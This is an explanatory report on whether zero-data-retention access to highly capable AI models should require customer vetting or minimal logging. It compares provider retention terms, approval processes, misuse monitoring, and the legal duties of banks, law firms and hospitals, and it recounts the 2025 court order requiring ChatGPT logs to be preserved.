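# Should zero-data-retention access to highly capable AI models require customer vetting or minimal logging?

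## What does zero data retention mean, and what can the provider still see?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider of an AI model does not store a customer's prompts or outputs after processing the request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offer it to some business customers, as do the cloud companies that resell their models. People who use the ordinary chat apps cannot get it. Customers who want it tend to handle health data, financial records or unpublished research, which they have often promised someone else they will protect.

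Deletion protects that material but also destroys evidence of misuse. A provider can judge each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests, and under ZDR the earlier ones are gone. Anthropic gave this reason in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* when it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models in June 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer ZDR. The practical question is whether ZDR access to the most capable models should require customer checks, a reduced safety record, both, or neither. The answer depends partly on what ZDR deletes, which is less than the name suggests.

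### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital's software asks a model to summarize a patient's discharge letter. It sends the request through the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel through which other companies' programs send requests to the provider. Content means the prompts, files and outputs, which here are the instruction, the letter and the summary. It doesn't include data about them, such as the time or length of the request.

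The letter travels encrypted, and the provider's side decrypts it on arrival. A third company may handle this step. OpenAI, for example, uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt requests that a customer restricts to American or European servers. The model then works on the plain text in memory, even under ZDR, because it needs that text to summarise the letter.

Per-request classifiers are automated checks that run alongside the model, judging each exchange as it happens without needing stored history. Microsoft, for example, which sells models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, evaluates prompts and answers in real time and filters out harmful content above a set threshold.

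After the provider returns the summary to the hospital, traces of the exchange can remain in a prompt cache, application state, an abuse-monitoring log, and account and billing records.

The prompt cache speeds up processing. To read a text, the model computes intermediate numbers, called key-value states, for each token (a word or a piece of one). If the hospital opens every request with the same two pages of instructions, the provider can save the numbers for those pages and skip the work next time. OpenAI caches only these numbers, not the tokens themselves, and may hold them, encrypted, for at most 24 hours in storage on the machine that does the computing. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory, according to its developer guide, *API and data retention*. For its newer models, Google by default writes the cache to disk when memory runs out, also for at most 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini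 Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how customers whose policies forbid any storage on disk can turn this off.

Application state is the data a feature must keep to work. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main interfaces for developers, stores each response for 30 days by default and keeps conversation objects until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's batch service, which accepts many requests at once and processes them later, keeps its data for 29 days.

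An abuse-monitoring log is a provider's temporary store of content and derived data, kept to detect and investigate misuse. OpenAI creates one by default for API use and keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or to protect someone from harm. The log may hold the discharge letter, the summary, and the classifier results for both. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic also normally deletes API content within 30 days. Anthropic's developer guide, however, says that conversation content is not retained by default except on its most capable models, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. Google logs more selectively. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may log prompts after a classifier flags suspected misuse, and it then keeps them for up to 90 days.

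Account and billing records hold no content at all. OpenAI files them under "system data", along with user profiles, usage statistics and support requests.

### What the promise covers

ZDR works on the abuse-monitoring log and on application state. For a customer of the OpenAI API, the change looks like this:

| Where data can sit | Ordinary use | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Memory during processing | Content, while the request runs | No change |
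| Prompt cache | Key-value numbers, up to 24 hours | No change |
| Application state | Varies by feature: minutes, 30 days, or until the customer deletes it | No content on eligible features, with small exceptions; other features still store it |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Content and classifier results, up to 30 days | Content left out, except flagged images |
| Account and billing records | Kept | No change |

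Other companies word the promise differently. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) "after the API response is returned". Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS states in *Data retention* that, under its strictest setting, it writes no request or response data to lasting storage and shares none with the model's developer.

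Zero data retention (ZDR) also depends on which feature the customer uses. If the hospital's programmer sends the letters as an overnight batch, Anthropic's API accepts the job and stores the data, even under ZDR. Anthropic treats this as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement. AWS is stricter and rejects requests for storage from accounts in its zero-retention setting. It also warns that setting the "store" option to false does not always prevent retention. With some models, AWS may still keep the data for safety review, where the customer can no longer retrieve it.

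Google uses the term most loosely. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber restrictions, Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment and run automated analysis on them. Google's terms for that model don't give it the right to have staff read the logs, so it describes the logging as "ZDR-aligned" for customers who have signed a Cloud Master Agreement. Those customers cannot encrypt the logs with their own keys. There may be good reasons to accept this scheme, but keeping a log of content for 30 days is a form of retention.

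### Promises that resemble it

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* lists three questions that anyone who sends private data to an AI service might ask: where the provider stores it, how long it is kept, and what the provider does with it. ZDR answers the second question, but customers often mistake it for an answer to a different one.

A provider can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs that data for up to 30 days. A hospital without ZDR could truthfully tell patients that their letters aren't used to train models, even while the provider kept copies in its logs.

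Data residency determines the region where a provider stores content. At OpenAI, it does not cover system data. Residency is a separate commitment from ZDR, but OpenAI generally requires customers who want storage outside the United States to get approval for ZDR or a related control first.

Modified abuse monitoring is the arrangement most similar to ZDR. At OpenAI, it keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log, as ZDR does, but doesn't restrict the storage of application state, so customers can still use features that store data. Microsoft offers an arrangement of the same name, under which it neither stores prompts for abuse review nor has people read them. Microsoft may still use automated review as requests come in. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, it may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. In an older version of its guidance,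 Microsoft acknowledged that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

Encryption limits who can read a log, but the provider is still retaining the log, even if nobody opens it. A provider that holds the keys can still read the contents. Encryption protects more when only the customer holds the keys, because the provider's staff then cannot read the content even if they have the file. Several newer monitoring schemes are based on that idea.

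The hospital in the example may not need ZDR. Anthropic has a separate arrangement for organisations subject to HIPAA, the American health privacy law. This arrangement allows some retention and relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic tells customers with patient data to use it and says they do not also need ZDR.

### What survives under ZDR

Per-request classifiers still run under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI says its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic has given eligible customers a temporary ZDR option on some of its most capable models, and *Covered Models* says the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic under that option. A provider can therefore refuse a request under ZDR and suspend the account that sent it, but it cannot compare the request's text with the account's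 earlier requests. That would be cross-request detection, which means finding misuse by analysing many requests, sessions or accounts together, and it needs some kind of stored record.

OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and, even under ZDR, keeps images flagged as possible cases for manual review. The law requires it to report apparent cases. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also store and review flagged images, and may report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports, or to another authority.

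Anthropic and OpenAI have different ZDR rules for text. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. OpenAI lists no such standing exception for text, but it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, with advance written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

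Anthropic also says that it "still retains User Safety classifier results" under ZDR to enforce its usage policy, but that article gives no retention period. Under its general rules for business customers, Anthropic keeps classification scores for up to seven years if a classifier flags a chat as a violation. It doesn't specify whether this covers ZDR customers. According to an older, undated text, *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic kept the scores for seven years "for all products". Seven years is therefore a fair guess for flagged exchanges under ZDR. Neither current article gives a period for the far larger number of exchanges that no classifier flags.

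OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs contain both content and metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs. Its ZDR terms remove only the content. Read literally, they imply that the classifier outputs stay in the log, presumably for the usual 30 days.

The provider also keeps account and usage data, so it still knows who pays and how much they use. Together with the classifier results, these form what can be called safety metadata, which describes a request without including its content. Examples are the time, account, network address, token count and classifier score. For the discharge letter, the metadata might be a single line recording the hospital's account, the time 02:14, 1,900 input tokens, 240 output tokens and a low risk score, with nothing about the patient. How much misuse a provider could spot from such lines is contested.

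### Checking the customer and recording the use

Two kinds of safeguard could fill the gap that ZDR leaves. The first, customer vetting, is any check of who a customer is and what it will use the model for, made before or during access. Vetting can be as light as a sales team reading an application form or as thorough as a know-your-customer (KYC) check modeled on banking, in which the provider verifies who the customer is and who owns it, screens it against sanctions lists, and repeats the review over time. OpenAI already requires customers to get its approval before using ZDR, which is vetting in a loose sense.

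Minimal logging means keeping only the data needed for safety monitoring. The provider might keep safety metadata but no content, or it might keep content in a form that its own staff cannot read. In some designs, the content stays in the customer's storage, where the provider's automated systems analyse it.

Vetting establishes who the customer is, while logging records what the account does, and neither can replace the other. If the hospital passes an identity check in January and a thief steals its API credentials in March, the check's findings are still true, but only a record of the requests could show that someone else is now sending them. Conversely, a log might show that an account sent four thousand questions about growing a dangerous bacterium, but the provider could not tell from the log alone whether the account belonged to a vaccine laboratory.

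For ZDR access to the most capable models, a provider or a regulator therefore has four policies to choose from:

- Require neither. Any business customer can have ZDR on request, and the provider relies on per-request classifiers and the existing exceptions, such as the one for flagged images.
- Require vetting only. The provider checks the customer, once or repeatedly, and then keeps no record of use for safety purposes.
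- Require minimal logging only. Any business customer can have the arrangement, and the provider keeps safety metadata, or content its staff cannot read, for a set period.
- Require both. The provider checks the customer and also keeps the reduced record, so that it can compare what the customer said it would do with what its account did.

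## How do providers decide who gets zero retention today?

Most businesses that want ZDR have to ask a salesperson for it. The provider decides whether they qualify and publishes little about how it decides. For many models on Google and AWS, a customer instead gets ZDR through the type of contract it has signed or by changing a setting. The rules are tighter for the most capable models, and a customer who buys one through a cloud company may also need approval from the model's developer.

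### Applying

To get ZDR from OpenAI, a hospital must first ask the sales team whether it is eligible, then get OpenAI's approval and accept "additional requirements", which OpenAI's developer guide does not list. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers ZDR to "qualifying organizations", but the hospital can't look up what it would have to show to qualify.

One public condition is that a ZDR customer must make sure its users follow OpenAI's policies and must do any moderation and reporting the law requires. This matters most when the customer's product serves other people. If a software company sells a letter-writing tool to forty clinics, the clinics' staff are downstream users, meaning they reach the model through another firm's product rather than as OpenAI's customers. The software company has to police their use, and under ZDR OpenAI keeps almost no text to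 check how well it does so.

Anthropic also sends applicants to its sales team. Companies that use Claude Code, its programming tool, with API keys rely on their ZDR arrangement for the API. On the Enterprise plan, only "qualified accounts" can have ZDR, and the customer's own administrator cannot switch it on. The account team submits an internal request, and Anthropic confirms eligibility, enables ZDR and records the change in an audit log. Each organisation on Anthropic's system needs its own approval, so Anthropic asks customers with several organisations to tell the sales team.

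Anthropic's arrangement for patient data is easier to get. An eligible hospital can turn it on from the web console. A legal representative downloads the agreement and a guide and accepts the terms, and the controls take effect within about an hour. A likely reason is that this arrangement lets Anthropic keep some data, so Anthropic gives up less by granting it.

Microsoft has the clearest entry rule. Its nearest equivalent to ZDR is modified abuse monitoring, and only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Applicants must fill in a form and meet further requirements. In an older FAQ about such forms, Microsoft told applicants to select their intended use and give an organisational email address. It promised a reply within five to ten business days, though some reviews took longer. A small clinic with no account team can still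 use most of the models without registering, but it can't have the monitoring changed unless it belongs to an eligible programme.

Google decides mainly by contract. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts from customers on its standard online terms, but it exempts customers with a Cloud Master Agreement by default. The exemption covers only the abuse log, so customers who want zero retention must also follow the steps Google Cloud lists for preventing other storage. For example, they must set the "store" option to false in one of the main interfaces, because the default is true. They must also avoid the features that draw on Google Search and Google Maps, because neither lets them turn storage off. The Search feature keeps queries for up to three days, and the Maps feature keeps prompts and outputs for thirty.

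Bedrock customers choose a retention setting for each region, and for many models they can choose zero without anyone's permission. AWS retains nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, for example, even if the customer's setting would allow it. A company can also write a policy that stops its staff from choosing anything but zero retention. The rules are different for models whose developers require a record.

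### Features that fall outside the approval

Once OpenAI approves a customer, the customer can use a new settings tab to choose ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for the whole organisation. Each project can follow that choice, pick the other control, or turn both off. The hospital could use ZDR for its discharge letters and let a less sensitive project, such as a visitor chatbot, use features that store data.

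OpenAI excludes functions from ZDR mostly by endpoint, the address through which software reaches a particular function. The main text endpoints and the live speech endpoints are eligible. The endpoints for stored files, batches, fine-tuning, saved conversations and hosted agents are not, and may keep data even when ZDR is on. Image generation is eligible only with certain models. Customers who keep their data outside the United States need approval for an "enhanced" version of ZDR or of modified abuse monitoring before they can send images.

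Anthropic similarly excludes batches from ZDR, along with stored files, code that runs on Anthropic's servers, and the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans. The API may accept a request that uses an excluded feature, but in Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic blocks features that need to store prompts or answers. Developers can still fall outside the arrangement by signing in with a personal account, so Anthropic offers a setting that forces them to use their company's account.

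These exclusions reflect what each feature needs to store. The provider has to store a batch until it runs, whether it contains discharge letters or attempts to write malicious software. Excluding batches from ZDR therefore does little to direct scrutiny towards dangerous uses.

### Models that require retention

Anthropic also excludes models because of what they can do. A Covered Model is one that Anthropic considers a substantial step up from earlier generations, with elevated risk if someone misuses it. Anthropic mentions capability thresholds in its policy but doesn't state them. Its list contains six models:

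- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, designated on 9 June 2026
- Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, designated on 31 August
- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, designated on 9 November

Any commercial customer can use the Fable models, but only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and 5.1 use the same underlying models as Mythos 5 and 5.1, with extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

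By default, Anthropic requires prompts and answers from all six models to be stored for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers them. They are then deleted automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. Automated systems check the stored text. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

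A ZDR customer can accept this rule for only part of its work by turning on 30-day retention in one workspace, a division of its Anthropic API account. Anthropic then accepts requests to Covered Models from that workspace, while the others keep ZDR. A request to Fable 5 from a workspace without 30-day retention returns an error. On Microsoft Foundry, the customer needs a separate Azure subscription to divide its work this way.

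Some customers can avoid the rule for now. Anthropic lets "eligible customers" use the three Fable models under ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic or the customer's cloud company contacts those it considers eligible, and others can apply by form. This is a temporary arrangement ahead of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic announced the scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, where it promised ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 "until EFS is ready". By early December 2026, its API guide listed EFS as available to eligible organisations and had renamed the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR".

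Anthropic says EFS is meant for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data. The company doesn't say what proof of these obligations it wants, or whether having them is enough to qualify. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* also states that completing the form does not guarantee access.

A hospital that summarises its own letters meets the limit to internal applications, but a company that sells a letter-writing tool to forty clinics does not, because the clinics are its customers. For such cases, Anthropic lets the makers of "certain products built on Claude" extend the option to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. It does not specify the products or the terms, or say whether Anthropic or the product's maker checks the clinics. This matters because the maker may be the only one of the two that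 has dealt with them.

### Buying the same model through a cloud company

The retention rule for the same model can depend on which company sells it. When a customer with ZDR buys OpenAI's models directly, OpenAI keeps the customer's text out of its abuse-monitoring log. When the models are bought through Bedrock, AWS stores classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically, though eligible customers may ask for full ZDR and a few of OpenAI's openly released models are exempt. On its agent platform, Google Cloud classes every version of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna as "Advanced AI" and by default logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Before a project can use these models, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept a special safety addendum.

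Both cloud companies can make exceptions, but they must involve the model's developer. AWS and the developer review requests for ZDR on restricted models account by account and model by model. For Claude models that require retention, AWS grants ZDR to customers who are eligible for EFS. Google can exempt approved projects from its addendum if the developer offers ZDR for that model and agrees to the exemption. A hospital that has bought cloud services from Google for years may therefore depend on a decision by Anthropic or OpenAI, a company it may never have dealt with.

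The rules also differ on who can see retained records. On Bedrock, AWS staff may review Fable prompts and answers inside AWS, and AWS doesn't pass them to Anthropic. Google Cloud says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says data retained on Google's agent platform stays within Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the data inside Google's cloud. Google does say that model developers run automated tools on the logged data, but customers such as hospitals would probably want a clearer answer.

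Microsoft adds that some advanced models "may have more stringent criteria" for turning off abuse monitoring, but it doesn't name the models or the criteria. Anthropic's data terms cover Claude in Foundry, so a Foundry customer may face two sets of rules, depending on the model.

The table compares the five companies' terms on the dates shown. Microsoft's are several months older than the rest.

| Provider | Terms as of | Who can get it | Who decides | Main exclusions | How the provider can limit or end it |
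|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 23 November 2026 | "Eligible" customers who accept additional requirements | OpenAI | Endpoints that store data, such as files and batches | Written notice that a model is no longer eligible for that customer |
| Anthropic API | 4 December 2026; Covered Models policy, 24 November | Organisations that apply through sales | Anthropic | Features that store data; Covered Models without special authorisation or EFS | For the temporary Fable option, change or withdrawal, including after misuse |
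| Microsoft Foundry (modified abuse monitoring) | 11 June 2026 | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme | Microsoft | Possibly some advanced models, under stricter criteria | Suspension for severe, recurring or uncorrected abuse, under guidance from 2025 |
| AWS Bedrock | 23 November 2026 | Any customer on models that permit it; others by request | The customer, or AWS with the developer | Fable models without special approval | No withdrawal procedure in the retention guide |
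| Google Cloud agent platform | 23 November 2026 | Master Agreement customers on ordinary Gemini models; approved projects on some others | The contract, or the developer's approval | "Advanced AI" models without special approval; Search and Maps features | Suspension for severe, recurring or uncorrected abuse |

### How a provider can take it back

OpenAI reserves the right to override a customer's ZDR approval in two ways, which it calls Private Retention and Safety Retention. Both apply to a particular customer's use of particular models. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, and the customer keeps ZDR on models the notice does not cover.

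The only stated trigger for Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", is the notice itself. Once it applies, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. OpenAI's staff may not read the content unless the law requires them to. Private Safety Processing, an automated OpenAI system that looks for patterns across related requests, monitors the content instead.

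It isn't entirely clear how much content this involves. OpenAI says in its general description that it will retain "customer content", with no limit. In its entry for the newer Decisions API, it says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. It adds that the same policy governs the much more widely used Responses API. On that reading, many of the hospital's letters would never enter the log, though the hospital couldn't know which ones did.

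OpenAI can keep and read flagged content when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, a power it calls Safety Retention. Content that its classifiers don't flag stays under the customer's existing arrangement.

Suppose a classifier mistakes the hospital's letter about a patient's overdose for a request for drug-making advice. Under Safety Retention, a reviewer at OpenAI could read the letter. Under Private Retention, no reviewer could read it unless the law required it, but OpenAI might be storing letters that no classifier had flagged. A customer mainly worried about people reading its files might prefer Private Retention, while one that has promised to leave no copies anywhere would have trouble using either.

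OpenAI lets some regulated customers continue after a switch. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can keep sending patient data through the covered endpoints once OpenAI has set up the hospital's account for the new arrangement. Customers who store data in Europe can also keep it there under either power.

Both powers have a weakness for investigating misuse, because they work only from the day of the switch. OpenAI can't recover the text of earlier requests, so it has to decide based on classifier results, account data or an outside tip. Written notice is fair to an innocent hospital, but a customer misusing the model also learns that recording is about to begin, and could stop or move to another provider. OpenAI doesn't state in its guide how much notice it gives.

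Anthropic has less need for a power like Safety Retention, since it may already keep flagged sessions under ZDR. It has also reserved the right to change or withdraw the terms of the temporary Fable option, for misuse or other reasons, and the policy doesn't promise a notice period. A company that builds an internal system on Fable under ZDR therefore risks losing those terms even if it does nothing wrong.

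Microsoft's published procedure for handling abuse was gentler, at least in guidance from 2025. Microsoft said customers typically had a chance to explain or correct the problem, unless the abuse was severe or recurring. If they didn't fix it, they could lose access to the service.

### What approval tests

A provider that says it approves ZDR customers might be checking whether they buy enough or have the right contract, who they are, what they will use the model for, or how they have behaved in the past. Only the last three checks have much to do with misuse, but the published rules are mostly about purchases and contracts.

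All the providers consider **commercial eligibility** in some form. Microsoft wants applicants to have an account team or belong to a programme, and Google looks at the contract. On its Enterprise plan, Anthropic offers ZDR for Claude Code only to qualified accounts. These criteria do some incidental screening, since someone using a stolen credit card is unlikely to have a Microsoft account manager. But size and contract type are poor measures of risk, because a large customer can have a dishonest employee and plenty of small clinics are harmless.

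None of the five providers publishes identity verification as a condition of ordinary ZDR. Microsoft comes closest by asking for an organisational email address, which shows only that the applicant can use that address. Anthropic asks for much more when customers want to use its models for sensitive security work. Under its Cyber Verification Program, it asks for details that let it verify the organisation and the applicant, a description of the work, and a signed statement about security controls. Enrolled customers must still accept data retention unless they have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

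**Stated purpose** plays a small part. Microsoft's older instructions made applicants choose a use from a form, and Anthropic limits the temporary Fable option to internal business applications. Neither company says in those rules how it checks the stated purpose. Anthropic also refers to privacy and regulatory obligations, but those concern why a customer needs confidentiality, not what it will ask the model to do. A bank may have a strict legal duty to protect its clients' records and still employ someone who uses the model to break into a competitor's network.

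None of the five providers mentions **past conduct** in its published conditions for approving ZDR, though conduct can be a reason to withdraw it later. A provider could review an applicant's earlier use before approval, because a customer on ordinary API terms will often have left up to 30 days of logs.

The sales teams may well do more than these documents describe. OpenAI's "additional requirements" could include an identity check, and Anthropic's eligibility review could include a search for past violations. Providers also have a reasonable argument for keeping some criteria private, because a dishonest applicant could use a full list to prepare a convincing application. But they can still publish the kinds of checks they make, as Anthropic does for its cyber programme. Until they do the same for ZDR, outsiders can't tell whether an approved customer has passed a safety check or only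 a commercial one.

The published rules don't schedule a second check of customers either. If a criminal group bought a small software company that already had ZDR, the rules wouldn't require the provider to look at the new owners.

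## Why do enterprises refuse to let providers keep their data?

Companies that insist on ZDR don't usually object to monitoring itself. Banks have long monitored their own staff for data theft. Anthropic worked with more than 100 corporate customers on an alternative to its 30-day retention rule and reported that they generally understood the safety reasons for retention. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, still found it hard to use a model that required it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

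Anthropic published its account while launching a product to solve the problem, so it had a reason to make the customers sound agreeable. But the customers' own statements in the announcement are also mostly about who holds the logs and the keys. Much of the text customers send to a model is about people to whom they owe duties of confidence. Most of those duties allow a 30-day copy, but only on conditions that can be expensive to meet.

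### Duties to clients, patients and customers

Suppose a bank is advising on an unannounced takeover, and an analyst asks a model to check the valuation. The prompt contains the target's name and the price. Anyone who reads it could trade on it, so under securities law, banks are expected to control who sees such non-public information. In the European Union, the companies involved and their advisers must also keep lists of the people working for them who have access to it.

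These rules don't limit how long a supplier may store an encrypted file, and banks already keep deal papers with cloud companies. The difficulty starts when a reviewer at the AI provider opens the prompt, because the bank then has another insider, whom it didn't choose or train. For this reason, many of Anthropic's customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees. One bank said it welcomed the newer scheme because its logs would stay in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

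Bank secrecy laws can be stricter. In Switzerland, a banker who reveals a client's confidential information can go to prison. A Swiss bank may therefore need to get the client's consent or remove the client's identity before a foreign supplier can store the bank's prompts.

A law firm worries about both the confidentiality and the legal privilege of a memo to its client. Its duty of confidentiality covers almost everything it learns while acting for the client. Privilege is narrower. It stops an opponent from demanding certain lawyer-client communications as evidence, and the client can lose it if the firm shares them with outsiders. Neither rules out using suppliers. The American Bar Association's model rules ask lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, and firms routinely store privileged files with outside companies that work for them in confidence.

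That reasoning applies less well to an AI provider that reads documents to police misuse, because the provider is acting partly in its own interest. A court might still find that the privilege survives, but few firms would want to risk a client's privilege to find out.

The documents governing a particular case may prohibit the firm from letting a provider keep its data. A client's terms of engagement might forbid outside storage. In litigation, a judge often issues a protective order, which restricts the other side's confidential documents to listed people and to suppliers who have signed an undertaking. If the firm pastes those documents into a model whose provider keeps a log and hasn't signed, it may breach the order immediately, and deleting them on day 30 wouldn't cure the breach.

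HIPAA lets an American hospital have an outside company handle patient records if the company signs a business associate agreement. This contract sets out what the company may do with the records, requires safeguards and breach reports, binds subcontractors, and provides for the return or destruction of the data when the contract ends, where feasible. The company may store records under those terms. The hospital generally needs the agreement even if the company deletes the records immediately, because the company has still handled readable patient data.

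So HIPAA doesn't forbid 30-day retention, but the hospital can use only the products the provider is willing to cover. Anthropic makes Covered Models available under its agreement only in certain configurations. According to Anthropic documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services to life-science companies, there is no such configuration for Claude Code or for Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. Under those terms, the hospital's programmers couldn't use Fable on patient records in Claude Code even if the hospital accepted the 30-day retention.

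A European hospital must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose storage-limitation principle allows an organisation to keep identifiable personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so a hospital could defend keeping data for 30 days to detect misuse if it could explain why a shorter period wouldn't work.

The GDPR's rules on processors are harder to satisfy. A processor is a company that handles personal data on behalf of another, called the controller, and follows the controller's documented instructions. If an AI provider decides for itself to keep a hospital's patient letters to look for hackers, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose, which would make it a controller for that part of the work. The hospital would then need a legal ground for giving health data to a second controller, and the GDPR offers few.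 A contract could try to avoid this by making safety monitoring one of the hospital's instructions. It is plausible that the provider is acting on the hospital's behalf when monitoring protects the hospital's own account, but less so when the provider mainly wants to protect people unconnected to the hospital.

A **software company** may object even if the only secrets it holds are its own. A coding agent, which edits and tests programs with little supervision, reads files as it works and sends them to the model. After a few weeks of work on one project, the provider's log could contain most of the codebase, including any passwords left in the code. No privacy law stops the company from sharing its own code. Trade-secret law requires reasonable steps to keep a secret, and a confidentiality agreement with a supplier will often be enough. Whether to share its own code is therefore a commercial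 judgment, but client contracts may decide the matter for code the company writes or maintains for others. In Anthropic's announcement, Factory, which sells coding agents, described its customers' code and data as some of their most valuable intellectual property.

Contracts also make retention difficult for companies with no special secrecy duty. Anthropic's customers told it that taking on another "trusted data vendor" means notifying all their own customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules for storing and auditing data. Under the GDPR, a processor that has general permission to use subcontractors must notify its customers before adding or replacing one, and they may object. The company that sells a letter-writing tool to forty clinics would have to do this for all forty. It might already have listed Anthropic as a subcontractor, because handling text only in memory still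 counts as processing. But if its contracts promise that Anthropic stores nothing, it would have to renegotiate them before switching to Fable under the 30-day rule.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) made a similar point when the rule began in June. The research firm warned that using the new models overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no opt-out for that traffic. It also warned that any supplier could start using such a model overnight. A hospital that had refused to use Fable could therefore still have its patients' details logged because the company that runs its appointment system had accepted the terms. Forrester advised companies to write rules on logging and retention into their suppliers' contracts.

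### The order to keep deleted chats

Companies also worry that a provider will promise to delete their data and then be unable to. This happened at OpenAI in 2025.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other news organisations brought similar cases, and the publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting the logs. OpenAI argued that month that preserving them would be disproportionate and contrary to its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The publishers complained again on 7 May. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025) records their allegation that OpenAI had deleted a significant portion of the output logs from the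 Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT since 27 December 2023.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told customers that the order affected subscribers to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API content that OpenAI would normally have removed within 30 days.

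An unrelated copyright case thus affected even a hospital on ordinary API terms. If the hospital sent 500 discharge letters a day, OpenAI would normally have held records of about 15,000 at a time. By the time the duty to preserve data ended in late September, it would have held about 83,000.

Within days, Wang refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI had complained that the order broke its privacy promises. Stein replied that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to Dataconomy's *NYT forces OpenAI to retain chat data in court* (2025). Anthropic's 30-day rule has a similar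 exception for data it must keep by law, so customers can count on deletion after 30 days only if no court intervenes first.

OpenAI's ZDR customers were unaffected because it had no logs of their requests to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also unaffected, but only because the court clarified on 27 May that the order didn't cover them. OpenAI did store their conversations, so a different judge might have included them.

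Even under ZDR, a court could conceivably order an AI provider to start keeping data about customers' requests. In 2007, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file-sharing, to start keeping data about users' requests that had previously existed only in its server's temporary memory. Such an order could not recover requests that the provider had already discarded.

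OpenAI and the publishers eventually agreed to stop the collection. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to almost ninety web domains that the publishers chose, wherever the users were. Most of the domains appear to belong to small news sites.

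Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was still storing the remaining data from April to September 2025. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI wasn't giving it to the Times or the court at that time.

The publishers did get other logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts that they asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI proposed an anonymised sample of 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected this and ordered it to produce the whole sample. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had sufficiently weighed privacy against the logs' relevance, as *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations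 in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered.

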